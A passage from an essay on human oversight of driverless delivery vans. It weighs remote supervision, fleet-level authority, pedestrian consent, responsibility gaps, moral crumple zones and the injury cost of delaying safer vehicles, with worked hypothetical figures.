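A remote supervisor would also be seeing the duck chase for the first time, and only if the van's software sent a request for help. The software won't send one if it misclassifies a strange scene as an ordinary one. But people have general knowledge that the software may lack. Someone who has never seen a duck chase still understands that the woman is watching the duck and not the traffic.

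This is a good argument for help on request, as long as the ADS stops when its confidence is low. It is at least as good an argument for authority over the fleet, because a manager who learns of the first encounter can protect people in the other eight. It is a weak argument for moment-to-moment control, because the woman could cross the van's path before a remote supervisor had understood the picture.

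### Some choices need social or moral judgement

Discussions of machine ethics often turn to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway vehicle will kill someone whichever way it goes. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) argues that ordinary driving raises ethical questions too, because it distributes risk among road users. The risk a vehicle may impose on someone should depend on how vulnerable they are and whether they chose or agreed to it.

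A van that slows from 40 to 20 km/h along 200 m of road outside a school loses 18 seconds. At the lower speed, it could stop in time for a child it would otherwise hit at 40 km/h. Whoever sets the van's speed decides whether that protection is worth 18 seconds per delivery, even if they think of it as a scheduling decision.

The weak point in the argument is that people can make this judgement in an office months earlier, with more time and better data than they would have on the street. Judgement on the spot isn't reliably better, since human drivers show bias when they give way and couriers hurry to meet deadlines. Software may also become more responsive to reasons. *CARE Drive* (2026) proposes a way to test this in vision-language models, which interpret images and text together. Even if a model passed, people would still have to decide which reasons it should respond to.

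Some interactions between vehicles and pedestrians are hard to write rules for in advance. For example, a crossing guard may beckon a van forward while a child hesitates at the kerb. The van can wait and request help from a person, so such cases do not require constant human supervision. Speeds and passing distances are better set by public rules, which residents can see and dispute.

### Pedestrians bear a risk they did not accept

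Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, quote a father in Chandler, Arizona, whose ten-year-old son was nearly struck by a self-driving car being tested there. The companies said the cars needed real-world experience, but he objected, "I do not want to be their real-world mistake." San Francisco residents made similar complaints in public comments collected in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023), with some comparing themselves to lab rats or guinea pigs.

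But drivers don't ask pedestrians for permission before driving down their street, and traffic would stop if they had to. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of risky experiments on viruses, describes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's answer to this problem. He holds that each person has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system that works to that person's advantage. Delivery robots might meet this condition for a pedestrian who would otherwise encounter more mopeds, but probably not for a wheelchair user who never orders anything and now has to get past the robots.

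Maheshwari and Nyholm think a company wrongs pedestrians by holding unchecked power over them. On their account, a company dominates pedestrians if it can expose them to danger as it pleases and without penalty, while they can't contest the decision or easily avoid the danger. A good safety record would not answer this objection, because the company could still make its vehicles less cautious later.

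Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that ordinary driving may involve a little domination and that its benefits can outweigh this. That concession weakens their position, because the benefits of a driverless fleet that injures far fewer people might also outweigh any domination it involves. They reply that possible future benefits don't seem to outweigh the Chandler father's complaint, since he had no say in the trial. This reply is more convincing for an unproven test fleet than for one with a long, good safety record.

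A remote supervisor works for the company, so adding one gives pedestrians no more say than before. Goedicke and colleagues instead suggest a form of community consent borrowed from American research in emergency medicine. Unconscious patients can't agree to take part in that research, so researchers consult the community beforehand and publish their results afterwards. Public authorities could approve a fleet in a similar way, but they would need the company's data on crashes and near misses to make an informed decision.

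*Three Principles for Testing Safety Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) also starts from the protection of research subjects. It calls for companies to keep existing safety technology in place, report harm, and have a procedure for ending an experiment. Uber's test cars would have failed the first requirement, because Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's automated driving system was driving.

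Officials can also limit how many people a fault could affect. According to *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize* (Rogers, 2026), a bill in Washington, DC, revised in November 2026, would cap each company at 200 vehicles. It would also let a city department set the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. The lack of consent is therefore a reason to give the public authority over fleets, even if every vehicle has a supervisor.

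### Someone must be answerable

When a machine injures someone in a way nobody intended or foresaw, it may be unfair to hold anyone responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and putting a person at the controls seems to close it.

However, the law can compensate the victim without such a person, as German and British liability rules do. Compensation may not be enough, since an injured pedestrian may also want to know who decided to run the vehicle and why.

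The tracing condition gives a better reason to make someone answerable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven see its purpose as prevention, because people who understand a system and know that others will hold them responsible have a reason to correct it before it hurts someone. This suggests naming a senior manager who can change the software or halt the fleet, since a remote supervisor can usually do neither. But authority alone is not enough. Cruise's leaders could have taken their cars off the road after the 2023 crash but kept them running until the state suspended the permits.

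Whoever is responsible for the fleet also needs the relevant knowledge. *Meaningful human control* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle's supervisor who does not know the traffic rules and so lacks the understanding that tracing requires. Such a person could take the blame for a crash they were unable to prevent.

### Delay costs injuries

The main argument against requiring a human is that doing so could keep safer machines off the road. RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, models the harm from waiting by comparing a policy that admits automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with one that waits until they are 75% or 90% safer.

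RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of its 500 scenarios. In one, cars 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, improve to about 90% safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In the other, nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 and save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saves more lives over the long term in every scenario, and in the near term in most.

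The result depends on the cars being safer than human drivers from the start and improving as they drive more. The model counts all road deaths, not injuries to pedestrians, and covers cars sold to consumers. Kalra thought the best policy probably lay between the two extremes, because a public backlash after a crash could stop the industry. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was co-founder and president of Nuro, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the report.

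Human oversight does not always cause the delay that Kalra and Groves modelled. Waymo, for example, expanded while using human help on request. Safety drivers can even speed up learning, because they expose dangerous situations before anyone gets hurt. Permanently requiring a person on board is different, because it removes most of the saving that leads companies to buy the vans.

Monash University's *Safety assurance system for automated vehicles*, a submission to an Australian regulator, argues that taking the argument from lives saved seriously has radical implications for transport. Anyone who opposes requiring human supervisors only because it delays safer vehicles should also want human delivery drivers off the road once driverless vehicles are safer than they are.

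### How the sum changes for delivery

Suppose human drivers injure 100 pedestrians a year over a given mileage and driverless vans would injure 20. Replacing the drivers would then prevent 80 injuries a year. Waymo's record makes this ratio plausible for its robotaxis, but delivery vans may not have the same advantage. The human figures in the table are assumed to include injuries at delivery stops.

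| Assumption | Injuries with human drivers | Injuries with driverless vans | Effect of replacing the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The advantage carries over in full | 100 | 20 | 80 fewer |
| Frequent stops double the driverless vans' injuries | 100 | 40 | 60 fewer |
| The drivers are safer than average, by as much as British van drivers are safer than car drivers | 43 | 20 | 23 fewer |
| The drivers are safer and frequent stops double the driverless vans' injuries | 43 | 40 | 3 fewer |
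| Frequent stops multiply the driverless vans' injuries by seven | 100 | 140 | 40 more |

If the safety advantage carries over in full, the driverless vans would injure 20 people a year, and requiring a person on board could prevent at most those 20 injuries. If the expense of this rule leads the company to keep its human drivers, who would injure 100 people a year, the rule results in 80 more injuries a year. But if the vans would have injured 140 people a year, the same rule prevents 40 injuries.

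Regulators won't know in advance which assumption is right, so they could begin with a trial. If driverless vans took over 5% of the mileage for a year, good vans (20 injuries at full scale) would injure one person on average, and bad ones (140) would injure seven. If regulators allowed expansion only after three or fewer injuries, chance would lead them to approve the bad vans about 8% of the time and hold back the good ones about 2% of the time.

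If the vans are good, a trial would avoid 76 fewer injuries that year than full replacement, but if they are bad, it would add only two injuries instead of 40. The case for a trial therefore depends on how likely the vans are to be bad and on whether anyone could halt a full fleet quickly, since a fleet of bad vans that nobody could halt would add 40 injuries every year.

### A supervisor who cannot act in time

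A supervisor may also make a fleet seem safer than it is. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* warns that people can lose the ability to control an intelligent system while remaining technically in the loop or legally liable for it. Experiments on attention and takeover times support this warning for emergencies.

The false assurance a human supervisor provides does harm when it leads a company or regulator to relax other protections. For example, if a company's vehicles would injure 20 pedestrians a year without a supervisor, a supervisor who prevents one injury in ten would reduce that to 18. But if the company relies on the supervisor and releases worse software that would injure 25, the supervisor would reduce that only to 22.5, which is more than the 20 injured with the better software and no supervisor.

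This argument doesn't count against help on request, because a supervisor has time to think when the van is stationary. It also doesn't rule out a supervisor who makes only a small difference in emergencies, if the company keeps its software to the standard it would meet without a supervisor. Regulators could require this by disregarding the supervisor when they judge whether a vehicle avoids collisions well enough.

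### Blame for the person with the least power

A human supervisor may be blamed for failures that other people caused. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a supervisor to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Early news reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps supplying cooling water. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had ignored repeated problems with clogged filters.

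Elish also shows how rules can build in this kind of blame. American aviation rules make the pilot directly responsible for an aircraft that software flies most of the time. Certification rules count an autopilot as working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. A regulator would repeat the mistake with delivery vans if it accepted an alert to a remote supervisor as proof that the ADS had worked correctly.

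Operators sometimes deserve part of the blame. The safety driver in Tempe was watching a television show, and Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident at Three Mile Island worse. She objects to accounts that blame only the operator. In Tempe, the police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault, long before investigators described the flaws in its software and management.

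Misplaced blame can also be avoided. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the blame fell on its software and manufacturer. Elish points out that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction and that investigators had months to work before the story became public. Good records and enough time to investigate before assigning blame could protect remote supervisors in the same way. The law could also limit a supervisor's liability to what they had the time, information and authority to do.

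People outside the vehicle can also be blamed. Other drivers took the blame for rear-ending Google's test cars, although Elish suggests the cars may have driven in ways those drivers did not expect. A pedestrian who steps into the road to get around a stopped robot could be blamed too.

### A person lying in the road

Suppose a driverless parcel van turns into a dark residential street and stops 3 m from a man lying in the road, with nobody else around.

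Moment-to-moment control mattered only in the second or two before the van stopped, and the ADS braked without help. A remote driver relying on delayed video could now make things worse by trying to steer around the man.

Help on request is much more useful. A supervisor can call an ambulance and keep the van in place with its hazard lights on to shield the man from traffic. The supervisor is more likely to look at the man if the van's request is "Is this person hurt?" rather than "Can I pass on the left?", which is easy to approve quickly.

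A manager with authority over the fleet can keep other vans out of the street so that the ambulance gets through. A federal bill described in ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) would set national standards to stop automated vehicles from obstructing emergency services. If the van appears from its data to have touched the man, the manager can also halt other vans with the same software until engineers have checked it.

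It matters who is answerable when, for example, a van waits nine minutes for a reply because one supervisor has 40 requests to deal with. A supervisor who answered them in a sensible order should not take the blame for a manager's decision to employ too few people. The company should have to produce the records that show who made that decision.

If the software instead misclassified the man as a bag of rubbish, the van would steer around him with a metre to spare and complete the delivery without requesting help. No crash would appear in the statistics. The software would still have failed the tracking condition, because it treated a man who needed help like any other obstacle. A courier would probably have got out to check. The company could discover the failure only by searching its recordings for trips on which a van drove around something that might have been a person.
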